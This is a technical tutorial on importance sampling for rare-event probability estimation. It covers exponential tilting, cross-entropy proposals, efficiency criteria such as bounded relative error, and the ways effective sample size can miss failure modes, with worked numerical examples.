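# Importance sampling for rare failures: exponential tilting, the cross-entropy method and learned proposals

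## Why plain simulation fails for rare failures, and how importance sampling helps

Importance sampling is a Monte Carlo technique, meaning it computes a quantity by averaging over random simulations. The analyst simulates an altered version of the system in which the outcome of interest occurs often, then multiplies each run's result by a correction factor so that the average is still correct for the original system. Physicists devised the technique in the late 1940s to study radiation shields. Engineers and statisticians now use it to estimate the chance that an insurer fails or a power grid blacks out, events that an ordinary simulation almost never produces.

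The nominal distribution, with density f, is the original model's distribution over inputs or runs. The failure region is the set of inputs or runs on which the specified failure occurs, and p is its probability under the nominal distribution. The proposal, with density q, is the altered distribution that the analyst actually simulates. Many failures also come with a score S(x) that measures how close run x came to failing, and failure means S(x) ≥ γ for some threshold γ. In one example from Huang (2013), *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization*, S is the total of an insurer's claims and γ is the insurer's capital.

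### The cost of waiting for a failure

Plain Monte Carlo draws N independent runs from f and takes the fraction that fail. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, so the fraction has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. An error of 0.001 is harmless when p is one half and useless when p is one in a billion, so the figure to watch is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by p:

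relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of plain simulation depends only on Np, the expected number of failures in N runs. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a figure of 10¹¹ runs for p = 10⁻⁹. At one millisecond per run, this would take a little over three years.

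An analyst who stops a plain simulation too early usually gets an estimate of zero, which is worse than a noisy one. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, consider 10¹⁰ runs of a system whose failure probability p is 10⁻¹³. With probability above 0.999, no run fails and the estimate is exactly zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10⁻¹⁰, which is a thousand times too large. The standard error bounds don't help either. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, point out that the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds relate the number of runs to the absolute error and do not depend on p. For 10¹⁰ runs they give an error of about 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of zero tells the analyst almost nothing about a failure of probability 10⁻¹³.

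### Changing the distribution and correcting for it

Let I(x) equal 1 if run x fails and 0 if it does not. Then p is the integral of I times f, and multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average under q. So the analyst can draw x₁, …, x_N from q and compute

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is called the weight, or likelihood ratio. If the proposal makes a run a million times more likely than it really is, that run gets a weight of one millionth. The estimator p̂ is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is exactly p, provided that q(x) is positive wherever I(x)f(x) is positive. This support condition allows the proposal to leave out any runs that don't fail. If the proposal leaves out part of the failure region, p̂ converges to the probability of the remaining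 part, and nothing in the output shows the error.

The variance follows from the same algebra. The second moment of one weighted run under q is ∫ I w² q dx, and since wq = f,

Var(p̂) = (1/N) [∫ I(x) w(x) f(x) dx − p²]

If no failing run has a weight above c, the variance is at most cp/N, compared with roughly p/N for plain simulation, so importance sampling reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/c. The danger comes from failing runs that are less likely under the proposal q than under the nominal distribution f, because their weights exceed 1. If q falls off faster than f in some direction, the variance can be infinite. Huang therefore advises against a proposal with lighter tails than the nominal distribution.

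Owen uses a small example to show how much the choice of q matters. A software project has ten tasks, some of which must wait for others, and each takes an exponentially distributed time. The project takes about 18 days on average and counts as a failure if it takes more than 70. Plain simulation produced two failures in 10,000 runs. Owen first multiplied the mean time of every task by four, but one of the 10,000 runs then carried 43% of the total weight. He next increased the means of only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave p ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of plain simulation. The two failures from plain simulation would have suggested a value six times too high. Owen could find the critical path from a diagram of the ten tasks, but few models of interest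 come with such a diagram.

Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traced the identity to a June 1949 paper on radiation attenuation by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation. Gerald Goertzel described the same idea a week later as "quota sampling", and the name "importance sampling" first appeared in print in 1950. The theory of choosing q for rare events came later. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, derived an asymptotically optimal proposal among exponentially tilted distributions, which multiply the nominal density by exp(θx) and renormalise. *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits him with the first logarithmically efficient algorithm for sums of independent light-tailed steps, meaning that the estimator's second moment shrinks at the same exponential rate as p². A tutorial by de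 Boer and colleagues traces the cross-entropy method, which uses simulation to choose the proposal, to an algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 and developed from 1999 on.

### The ideal proposal and its circularity

The variance of p̂ vanishes when I(x)f(x)/q(x) takes the same value for every x that the proposal can produce. That value has to be p, because the average is p. Solving for q gives the zero-variance distribution:

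g(x) = I(x) f(x)/p

The ideal proposal is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight equal to the failure probability p, so a single run gives the exact answer. But it can't be used directly, because its formula contains p. For systems that evolve step by step, Barbot and colleagues note that the ideal proposal requires the failure probability from every state the system can reach, not just from the starting state.

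Still, we can compute g(x) up to the constant p for any run x already simulated, by evaluating I(x)f(x). The practical methods all approximate g with a q that a computer can both sample from and evaluate.

Jégourel and colleagues split this resemblance into two requirements. The proposal must produce failures often, and it must sample the failing runs in roughly their nominal proportions. The second requirement is easy to forget. If a proposal generates the same failing path every time, every run fails, but the weights are all equal. The sample variance is therefore zero, and the analyst gets a very tight confidence interval around the probability of that single path.

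That proposal breaks the support condition, but a proposal that satisfies it can fail in much the same way. Owen took two independent standard normal inputs and defined failure as either of them exceeding 6. Each input exceeds 6 with probability of about 10⁻⁹, so p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. He ran the cross-entropy method for ten rounds of 1,000 runs, starting from the origin. The proposal's mean moved out along one axis, and the estimate was about half the true value. p̂ was still formally unbiased, because a normal density is positive everywhere. But under a proposal with mean (0, 6), the first coordinate is still standard normal, so runs with x₁ > 6 are as rare as before, and no sample of practical size will contain one. The estimate is correct only on average over all possible samples, including the extremely rare ones that contain such runs. When Owen required both inputs to exceed 6, which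 leaves a single corner to find, the same method worked well.

### Chains, programs and properties

The standard model for systems that change over time is the discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a matrix P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, whatever happened earlier. Barbot and colleagues use two queues in a row as their running example. The state is the pair of queue lengths, and at each step a customer arrives, moves from the first queue to the second, or leaves. The system fails if it reaches five customers before it next empties.

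The weight of a run of the chain is the product of P(s, s′)/P′(s, s′) over all its steps, where P is the original transition matrix and P′ is the proposal's. The support condition then means that P′ can give a transition zero probability only if that transition ends the run safely.

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A typical formula is "a until b", which holds if a stays true until b becomes true. If a is "at least one customer is present" and b is "five customers are present", the formula expresses the overflow in the two queues. Numerical model checking computes such probabilities from the whole chain, without sampling error, but Jégourel and colleagues put its typical limit at about 10⁸ states, a tiny fraction of the number in many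 real systems. A simulation mostly needs only the current state in memory.

Modellers usually describe a large Markov chain compactly, as a queueing network or a list of guarded commands, rather than writing out its transition matrix. Each command has a condition under which it can fire and a rate that determines how likely it is relative to the others. A proposal that adjusts every transition separately needs memory proportional to the size of the chain, which simulation was meant to avoid. Multiplying each command's rate by a constant requires storing only one number per command, but the adjustment can't vary from state to state.

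In general probabilistic programs, the number and kind of random choices can differ from run to run, so x is an execution trace, which lists the random choices in order and where in the code the program made each one. The identity still holds because f(x) and q(x) are both products of the probabilities of the choices along the trace.

### Two directions of distance

The usual measure of how far a proposal lies from g is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

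D(g‖q) = ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/q(x)) dx

It is a directed distance. The forward version, above, averages under the target g; the reverse version, D(q‖g), averages under the proposal. Suppose that g divides evenly between two separate regions and that q copies one of them perfectly and never enters the other. The forward divergence is infinite, because q is zero where g is not. The reverse divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Even a proposal that covers only 1% of the failures in this way has a reverse divergence of just 4.6. (The reverse version has the opposite quirk as well: it is infinite as soon as q can produce a run that does not fail, so a method that minimises it generally has to soften the edge of the failure region first.)

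*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(D) runs are necessary and sufficient, where D is the forward divergence. We can check this rule against plain simulation, where q = f. The ratio g/f equals 1/p throughout the failure region, so D is log(1/p) and the rule gives 1/p runs, as it should.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates their bounds for g. With N = exp(D + t) runs, the expected value of |p̂/p − 1| is at most

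e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log(g/q) > D + t/2)

where the probability is under g. With N = exp(D − t) runs and a large t, p̂ almost certainly falls well short of p, provided that log(g/q) seldom drops far below its mean D. So too small a sample typically errs towards declaring the system safer than it is. The rule gives a scale and is no budget: when Owen read a 95% guarantee off one of the theorems, it demanded 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(D) runs.

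### What the weights reveal

In practice nobody knows D(g‖q), because nobody knows g. The analyst does have the weights, and the common diagnostic built from them is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single run holds all the weight. In Owen's software project example, the first attempt at importance sampling used 10,000 runs and had an effective sample size of 4.9.

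The effective sample size formula is less well founded than its popularity suggests. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed its derivation from a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. The formula is meant to give the number of direct draws from the target that would have the same variance, but its derivation relies on a chain of approximations, and they doubt that the result is even a reasonable substitute. It can never fall below 1, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance. It also ignores the quantity being estimated, which is a serious flaw for rare failures. Plain simulation gives every run weight 1, so 10¹⁰ plain runs without one failure have an effective sample size of 10¹⁰. Summing over only the failing runs fixes this particular problem, because the effective sample size for plain simulation is then the number of failures found.

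Such repairs don't help with failures that the proposal never reached, because those failures contribute no weights. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that a sampler which copies the target exactly on one part and never leaves it attains the maximum effective sample size at every N, however small the part. In a numerical test on a 16-dimensional target with eight separate clumps, a sampler that reproduced one clump scored about 0.99 of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Neural networks that Xu trained by minimising the reverse divergence settled on two of the eight clumps and missed 78–87% of the probability, but still scored 0.91 to 0.97. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, write that a large value indicates only that the weights are not strongly concentrated.

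Xu proposes searching for missed regions separately, by running an optimiser from many starting points. On test problems with known answers, this search estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. However, it requires first and second derivatives of the target density, which a program that only returns "failed" or "did not fail" does not supply, and it can miss a region that its random starts seldom lead to. Xu also proves that no method of this kind can certify that nothing is missing, because after any finite number of evaluations at finite precision, there is a second target that agrees with the first at every point examined but has almost all its probability elsewhere.

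## How the quality of a proposal is measured

Diagnostics such as the effective sample size can be computed only after the simulation. Theorists assess a proposal mathematically, by working out how the estimator behaves as the failure becomes rarer. They treat the problem as one member of a family indexed by a rarity parameter ε, with the failure probability p going to zero as ε does. For example, ε might be one over the buffer size for a queue, or the failure rate of the components for a reliability model.

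Write Y = I(x)w(x) for one weighted run, which has mean p under the proposal, and m₂ = E[Y²]/p² for its relative second moment. The squared relative error of one run is m₂ − 1, and averaging N runs divides it by N. Reaching a relative error of δ therefore takes about (m₂ − 1)/δ² runs, so the question is how fast m₂ grows as p shrinks. In plain simulation it equals 1/p. The standard criteria, from weakest to strongest, are:

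- logarithmic efficiency: log E[Y²] / log p → 2
- bounded relative error: m₂ stays below some constant
- vanishing relative error: m₂ → 1

The best possible limit for logarithmic efficiency is 2, because E[Y²] can't be smaller than p². Plain simulation has a limit of 1. A logarithmically efficient proposal may still need a number of runs that grows without bound, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. With bounded relative error, a fixed number of runs gives the same relative precision however rare the failure is. With vanishing relative error, a single run is enough in the limit.

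*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of an estimator that is logarithmically efficient but has unbounded relative error. In the example, p = exp(−η/ε) for a constant η, and the variance is p² times a polynomial in 1/ε. The practical difference between logarithmic efficiency and bounded relative error can be small. If the polynomial is linear, moving from p = 10⁻⁹ to p = 10⁻¹⁸ doubles the number of runs needed, while plain simulation would need a billion times as many. The two criteria coincide when p and E[Y²] both shrink like powers of ε, as they do in many reliability models. The paper also proves that the relative error can vanish only if the proposal converges to the zero-variance distribution.

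### When the reported error is wrong

An analyst doesn't know the true variance and has to estimate it from the same runs used to estimate the failure probability p. A proposal can have bounded relative error and still make the variance estimate worthless.

The standard error estimated from the runs can be far from the true one even when the relative variance is small. Suppose the weighted value of a run is p/√ε with probability ε and p/(1 + √ε) otherwise, so that its mean is p. The relative variance is (1 − √ε)/(1 + √ε), which is below 1. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 runs, the true standard error is about 1% of p. The large value is 1,000p, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, all the runs give the same value, so the estimated standard error is zero. If the large value appears once, the estimate is about 10% of p, which is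 ten times too large.

A sample without the large value gives an estimate of p that is only 0.1% too low. Bounded relative error also limits such losses in general. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, runs with total probability ε under the proposal contribute at most a fraction √(m₂ε) of p. The criterion therefore limits how much of p can come from runs too rare to appear in the sample, but it does not make the error bar reliable.

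L'Ecuyer and colleagues therefore look at higher moments. An estimator has bounded relative moments of order k if E[Yᵏ]/pᵏ stays below a constant. For k = 2 this is bounded relative error, and each order implies all the lower ones. They generalise logarithmic efficiency to order k in the same way. The variance of the sample variance depends on the fourth moment of Y, and a trustworthy confidence interval typically requires control of some moment above the second. In the example, the relative moment of order k grows like ε^(1−k/2) for k above 2, so the fourth relative moment is about a million. The same problem affects any ranking of two proposals by their sample variances.

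An estimator's relative error can vanish as ε → 0 while its higher relative moments grow without bound. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a system with two components of each of two types, which fails when both components of one type are down. The probability p of failure before the system returns to full working order is about ε⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the two type-1 components breaking in succession. Under their proposal, almost every run follows that path. The direct path through type 2 has probability of about ε¹² under the proposal, and a run that follows it has a weight of about ε², or ε⁻⁴ times p. Such runs therefore contribute about ε^(12−4k) to the relative moment of order k, which vanishes for k = 2 but grows without bound for k = 4. Raising the probability of the first step on that path from ε¹² to ε⁸ fixes the problem for every k.

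Confidence intervals also assume that the average of the runs is roughly normal. The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error of this approximation by a constant times E|Y − p|³/(σ³√N), where σ is the standard deviation of one run. In 1999, Bruno Tuffin defined an estimator as having bounded normal approximation if E|Y − p|³/σ³ stays bounded as ε goes to zero. In the example with the rare large value, this ratio is about 1,000. With 10,000 runs the bound is ten times the constant, which is too large to be useful because the error can't exceed 1.

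For Markov models of highly reliable systems, Tuffin also worked out which properties imply which others, and *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation* (Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin, 2005) restates the result. Bounded normal approximation implies that the proposal often produces the paths that contribute most to the variance. That in turn implies bounded relative error, which implies that the proposal often produces the paths that contribute most to p. None of these implications holds in reverse.

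### Counting computing time

The criteria so far count runs but ignore how long each run takes, which can be anywhere from a microsecond to an hour. Cancela and colleagues define relative efficiency as p²/(σ²t), where t is the average time per run, and require it to stay above a positive constant as p goes to zero. In effect, they judge a method by its variance multiplied by its computing time.

Their example is a communication network whose links fail independently, where failure means that two given nodes lose contact. The method chooses a few routes between these nodes that have no links in common. The nodes can communicate while any of these routes is intact, so the program only needs to build copies of the network in which every chosen route is broken. It draws the position of the next such copy from a geometric distribution and records all the copies before it as working. The results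 have the same distribution as those of plain simulation, so the relative error per copy still grows like 1/√p as the failure probability p shrinks, and the method does not have bounded relative error by the usual definition. But the average time per copy also shrinks. If the chance that every chosen route is broken is of the same order as p, a fixed computing budget gives a fixed relative precision.

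L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the average run time can also be misleading. If run times vary widely, the average may be modest while the probability of finishing even one run within the budget goes to zero.

### How many runs a proposal needs

Variance is one way to summarise the mismatch between a proposal q and the zero-variance distribution g. Another is the forward divergence D, which Chatterjee and Diaconis use in their exp(D) rule. Both depend on the ratio R(x) = g(x)/q(x), which for a failing run equals its weight divided by p. Under g, the arithmetic mean of R is m₂, and D is the mean of log R, so exp(D) is the geometric mean of R. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so a sample size based on variance is never smaller in order of magnitude than one based on D.

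Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the divergence and variance rules for repeated coin tosses. If the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin, the divergence rule gives about 3,700 runs and the variance rule gives about 2.8 million. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of tosses, and so does the ratio between them.

However, the rule is less precise when log R tends to be further from D. In the coin example, log R has a standard deviation of 3.9, so a change of one standard deviation changes the required number of runs by a factor of about 50. On a logarithmic scale, this matters less for long sequences, because D grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

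When log R varies a lot, D can be badly misleading. Suppose that a proposal reproduces 99.9% of the failures almost perfectly, but that R = exp(100,000) on the remaining 0.1%. D is then about 100, and the rule gives roughly 10⁴³ runs. But a few thousand runs would put the estimate within a few tenths of a percent of p, because missing the remaining failures lowers it by only 0.1%.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* replaces the rule with an exact condition. Along a family of problems, p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if R(x)/N converges to zero in probability for x drawn from g. A failing run x adds R(x)/N to p̂/p, so the condition means that a typical failure, if sampled, would contribute negligibly to the estimate. Convergence requires neither a finite variance nor a small D.

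In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) used several distances to derive lower bounds on the number of runs, for a fixed problem and without taking limits. One is the χ² divergence, which for the target g is the relative variance of a weighted run, m₂ − 1. The Kullback-Leibler and χ² divergences gave sharper bounds than symmetric distances such as total variation. This favours directed distances as a guide to sample size.

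### Useful estimates from proposals with terrible variance

A proposal can satisfy the exact condition, and so give good answers, even if it fails every variance criterion. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies failures that depend on the average of n independent random steps, with the number of runs growing as exp(rn). When r is too small, the estimator returns either zero or the probability of a smaller event, the part of the failure region that the proposal reaches often enough to appear in exp(rn) runs. The estimate rises towards p as r increases. Before it reaches p, the sample variance can look acceptable, so an analyst who stops when the reported error is small may stop too early.

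In one of their examples, the steps are standard normal and the system fails if their average is above 1 or below −1.2. The usual tilted proposal shifts the mean of every step to 1. With n = 20, a direct calculation gives p ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, of which the lower tail makes up 1%. Under the proposal, a run reaches that tail with probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³. Such a run would have a weight of around 10¹⁵, which raises m₂ to about 6 × 10¹⁸, compared with only 2.6 × 10⁵ for plain simulation. An analyst who compared variances would therefore choose plain simulation, but would probably see no failures in 10,000 runs. The same number of tilted runs would give an estimate about 1% too low, with a standard error of about 2%. Plain simulation would need more than two billion runs to bring its standard error below 1%.

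Choi and Glynn propose a measure that depends on the number of runs. If the relative error |p̂/p − 1| shrinks like exp(−δn) when the number of runs is exp(rn), then δ is the logarithmic relative accuracy at r. It equals r/2 for every r exactly when the proposal is logarithmically efficient. In the two-tailed example, the accuracy first improves with r, then stays flat once the tail missing from the sample dominates the error, and improves again only when the sample is large enough to include points from that tail. The better proposal therefore depends on how many runs the user can do and how much accuracy the user needs.

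*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), by Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, bases a criterion called probabilistic efficiency on this kind of observation. Under variance-based criteria, a proposal generally has to cover every dominating point, meaning every locally most probable point of the failure region that could inflate the variance, and finding them all may be infeasible in complicated problems. Probabilistic efficiency sets no condition on the variance. It requires only that the estimate have a small error relative to p, with high probability, for a number of runs that is not exponentially large. The two-tailed example shows why the number of runs is limited. More runs increase the chance that one of them has a weight of about 10¹⁵, which would ruin the estimate unless the sample were astronomically large.

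Bai and his co-authors say that the older criteria are safer wherever finding the dominating points is feasible, and they warn of underestimation. Omitting some of these points is acceptable only if they contribute little to p. In the two-tailed example, we can calculate that the omitted points contribute 1%. In Owen's example with two equally likely ways to fail, the same omission halved the estimate. An analyst could not tell from the runs alone which of the two cases applied.

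### Finding a failure versus estimating its probability

Some users want to know how a system fails as well as how often. Hult and Nyquist (2012), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Empirical Measures Arising in Importance Sampling*, suggest judging a proposal by its accuracy on all subsets of the failure region that are not too small, rather than on the region as a whole. If the probability of an unacceptable error falls like exp(−NJ) with the number of runs N, about log(1/δ)/J runs keep that probability below δ. The analysis requires the weights to have finite exponential moments, a much stronger condition than finite variance.

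A user who is testing software or auditing security may need only one failing run, in which case the weights don't matter. If a run drawn from the proposal q fails with probability q(A), where A is the failure region, the first failure takes 1/q(A) runs on average, so any proposal under which most runs fail is good enough.

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) shows that a proposal can find failures quickly and still estimate their probability badly. The nominal model generates a sequence of independent symbols, each 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. A sequence is a failure if its fraction of ones is at most 0.6, or between 0.97 and 0.99. One proposal generates ones with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.99, and each finds a failure in about two draws. But the second almost never generates the failures with few ones, which hold most of the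 failure probability. For sequences of 100 symbols they hold 86% of it, so the second proposal's estimate would typically be about a seventh of the true p.

Cohen nevertheless prefers the second proposal for discovery, because its failures are individually the most probable. A particular sequence with 99 ones has a nominal probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, while a particular sequence with 60 ones has about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Sequences with 60 ones contribute more to p only because there are about 10²⁸ of them. The most probable failing sequence may not be the most informative one for an engineer, since it may have little in common with most failures. Cohen's results also cover only independent symbols from a finite alphabet.

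*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* proves that a proposal's failure rate q(A) is at least exp(−D), where D is its forward divergence from g. A proposal with a small D therefore finds failures quickly, but a high failure rate does not imply that D is small.

### A single model has no rarity parameter

Nearly all of these criteria describe behavior in a limit, but a user often has one model with one value of p. For a single problem the definitions are uninformative, because any estimator with finite variance has a relative error below some constant. Even within a family of problems, the constant may be very large. A proposal whose m₂ never exceeds 10¹² has bounded relative error, but at p = 10⁻⁹ its m₂ could be a thousand times that of plain simulation.

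Whether a proposal is efficient also depends on the chosen family of problems. For example, the overflow of a queue becomes rarer if the buffer grows or if customers arrive less often, and a proposal that is efficient in one of these limits may not be efficient in the other. The bounds of Chatterjee and Diaconis and of Sanz-Alonso apply to a single fixed problem, but they involve divergences from the unknown g.

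If the model has a score, its threshold γ can serve as a rarity parameter. The user can lower γ until plain simulation produces enough failures to check the proposal, then raise it again. This test is sensible but can miss a mechanism that matters only at the original threshold. Suppose the score is usually standard normal, but a fault that occurs once in ten million runs pushes it above 6 half the time. At γ = 3, the fault accounts for less than 0.01% of failures, so a proposal that omits it passes the check, even though the fault accounts for 98% of failures at the original threshold of γ = 6.

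## Exponential tilting from large-deviations theory

Large-deviations theory describes how fast the probability of an extreme average falls as the number of random terms grows. The calculation that gives this rate also gives a proposal distribution. In the standard setting, a run consists of n independent steps X₁, …, Xₙ, such as an insurer's claims, each with density f. The run fails if the average of the steps is at least a, where a is above their nominal mean. The rarity parameter is 1/n.

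### The tilted density and Cramér's estimate

The cumulant generating function of one step is

Ψ(θ) = log E[exp(θX)]

and the tilted density is

f_θ(x) = exp(θx − Ψ(θ)) f(x)

The factor exp(θx) makes large values more likely when θ is positive, and subtracting Ψ(θ) in the exponent makes the density integrate to 1. The tilted mean is Ψ′(θ) and the tilted variance is Ψ″(θ), so the mean increases with θ. Tilting often changes only a parameter of the distribution. A normal with mean μ and variance σ² becomes a normal with mean μ + θσ² and the same variance, and an exponential with rate λ becomes one with rate λ − θ.

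The rate function is

I(a) = max over θ of [θa − Ψ(θ)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives Ψ′(θ) = a, which has a solution θ* for most light-tailed distributions. Tilting by θ* also moves the mean of each step to a.

Suppose that the analyst draws all n steps from f_θ* and calls their sum S. The weight of the run is then

w = exp(−θ*S + nΨ(θ*)) = exp(−nI(a) − θ*(S − na))

A failing run has S ≥ na, so its weight is at most exp(−nI(a)). The failure probability p is the expected weight of a run, with runs that don't fail counted as zero, so p ≤ exp(−nI(a)).

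For a lower bound, count only the runs whose sum lies between na and na + √n. By the central limit theorem, the tilted proposal produces such sums with a probability that approaches a positive constant. Each of these runs has a weight of at least exp(−nI(a) − θ*√n). The term in √n is negligible next to the term in n, and therefore

(1/n) log p → −I(a)

This is Cramér's estimate, named after the Swedish probabilist Harald Cramér, who studied the problem in the 1930s.

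Each failing run has a weight of at most exp(−nI(a)), so the second moment of a weighted run is at most exp(−2nI(a)). By Cramér's estimate, p² shrinks at the same exponential rate as this bound, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

For steps with a density, L'Ecuyer and colleagues quote a sharper approximation:

p ≈ exp(−nI(a)) / (θ*√(2πnΨ″(θ*)))

The same reasoning applied to the second moment gives m₂ ≈ θ*√(πnΨ″(θ*)/2), so the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows like √n. Each run has n steps, so the total work grows like n^(3/2). L'Ecuyer and colleagues also report that θ* is the only fixed tilt with logarithmic efficiency, and that no fixed tilt has bounded relative error in this setting.

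The tilt works so well because the tilted proposal resembles the zero-variance distribution in its whole shape as well as its mean. If a nominal run happens to have an average of at least a, its steps are distributed, for large n, much like independent draws from f_θ*. Choi and Glynn trace this fact to the Gibbs conditioning principle of statistical mechanics.

A proposal with the right mean but the wrong shape can do much worse than plain simulation. Choi and Glynn took n exponential steps with mean 1 and defined failure as an average above 1.3. They compared the correct tilt, an exponential distribution with mean 1.3, with a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and variance 1. With the same number of runs, the normal proposal gave much smaller estimates. We calculate that its forward divergence from the correct tilt is 0.50 per step, so it needs about exp(0.50n) runs, while plain simulation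 needs only about exp(0.038n).

### A normal variable above 5

Let Z be a standard normal variable and let failure mean Z ≥ 5, which has probability p ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. (Asking for the average of 25 standard normal steps to be at least 1 is the same problem.) The tilt that moves the mean to 5 gives the proposal N(5, 1), a normal with mean 5 and variance 1. The weight of a run x is

w(x) = exp(−5x + 12.5)

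The second moment is the nominal average of w over the failure region. Multiplying the standard normal density by exp(−5x) and completing the square gives a normal density centred at −5, multiplied by exp(12.5). So

E[Y²] = exp(25) · P(Z ≥ 10) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹³

which is about 6.7p². A relative error of 10% therefore takes (6.7 − 1)/0.01, or about 570 runs. Plain simulation would need 3.5 × 10⁸.

With the proposal N(γ, 1), m₂ is close to 1.25γ for large thresholds γ. The relative error is therefore unbounded, but it grows very slowly. At γ = 10, where p is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, m₂ is only 12.7, and 10% precision takes about 1,200 runs.

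The remaining inefficiency comes from draws that land away from where failures are concentrated. Half of the draws from N(5, 1) fall below 5, and the other half exceed it by 0.8 on average. Under the original distribution, failures exceed 5 by only 0.19 on average, because the normal density falls steeply there.

Tilting too far does more harm than this. Under N(10, 1), practically every run fails, but the runs just above 5, which make up most of p, almost never occur. A sample of 1,000 runs typically gives an estimate more than ten thousand times too low. One run then usually carries most of the total weight, which the analyst can take as a warning. Choi and Glynn show that, in general, a tilt that is too weak gives an estimate of zero until the sample is large enough, while one that is too strong gives a positive estimate that is too small. In their simulations with normal steps, the estimates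 settled at about the sample size that the theory predicts.

### A random walk that must climb

Tilting works even better for some problems in which the number of steps isn't fixed. Consider a walk that starts at 1, moves up one unit with probability 0.1 and down one unit with probability 0.9. It fails if it reaches 10 before 0. The standard formula for such walks gives

p = (9 − 1)/(9¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 2.29 × 10⁻⁹

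The weight of a tilted run is exp(−θ × net climb + Ψ(θ) × number of steps). The number of steps varies from run to run, so it makes sense to remove it from the weight by choosing the positive θ with Ψ(θ) = 0. This means solving 0.1e^θ + 0.9e^(−θ) = 1, which gives e^θ = 9. The tilted walk then moves up with probability 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the tilt swaps the original probabilities of moving up and down.

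Every successful climb from 1 to 10 has nine more steps up than down. Each step up multiplies the weight by 1/9 and each step down multiplies it by 9, so every success has weight exactly 9⁻⁹, about 2.58 × 10⁻⁹. The swapped walk succeeds with probability 8/9, and multiplying this by the weight gives p. The only randomness left is whether the walk succeeds, so the relative variance of one run is (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125. About 13 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 4.4 × 10¹⁰ for plain simulation.

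If the target rises above 10, the relative variance stays at about 0.125, so this proposal has bounded relative error. The walk climbs one unit at a time, so it always lands exactly on its target. The normal example lacks bounded relative error because its runs overshoot the threshold by varying amounts.

The same walk describes the number of customers in a single queue where one event in ten is an arrival and the rest are departures. Swapping the probabilities exchanges the arrival and service rates. Siegmund's 1976 proposal for sequential tests uses the same condition, Ψ(θ) = 0.

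### Failures on the other side

The proof of logarithmic efficiency used one geometric fact, that every failing run has S ≥ na. If the steps are vectors, θ* is a vector too, and the proof requires the whole failure region to lie on the far side of a plane through its most probable point. Convex failure regions satisfy this condition. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, unified the optimality results for tilted proposals in an abstract setting. But many systems can fail in more than one direction, and then a single tilt can give very inaccurate estimates.

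Suppose the system fails if Z ≥ 5 or Z ≤ −5.2. The failure probability is now p ≈ 3.86 × 10⁻⁷, and the lower region accounts for 26% of it. The upper region contains the most probable failure, so a straightforward application of the theory again gives N(5, 1) as the proposal. With 10,000 runs, an analyst would typically report 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of about 2.4%, although this estimate is 26% too low.

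Under N(5, 1), a run falls below −5.2 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴, and its weight would be more than 5 × 10¹⁶. These runs raise m₂ to about 2 × 10²³, compared with 2.6 × 10⁶ for plain simulation. Because they are so rare, the sample variance does not reflect this increase. The missed share of p is also far larger than the 1% in Choi and Glynn's two-tailed example.

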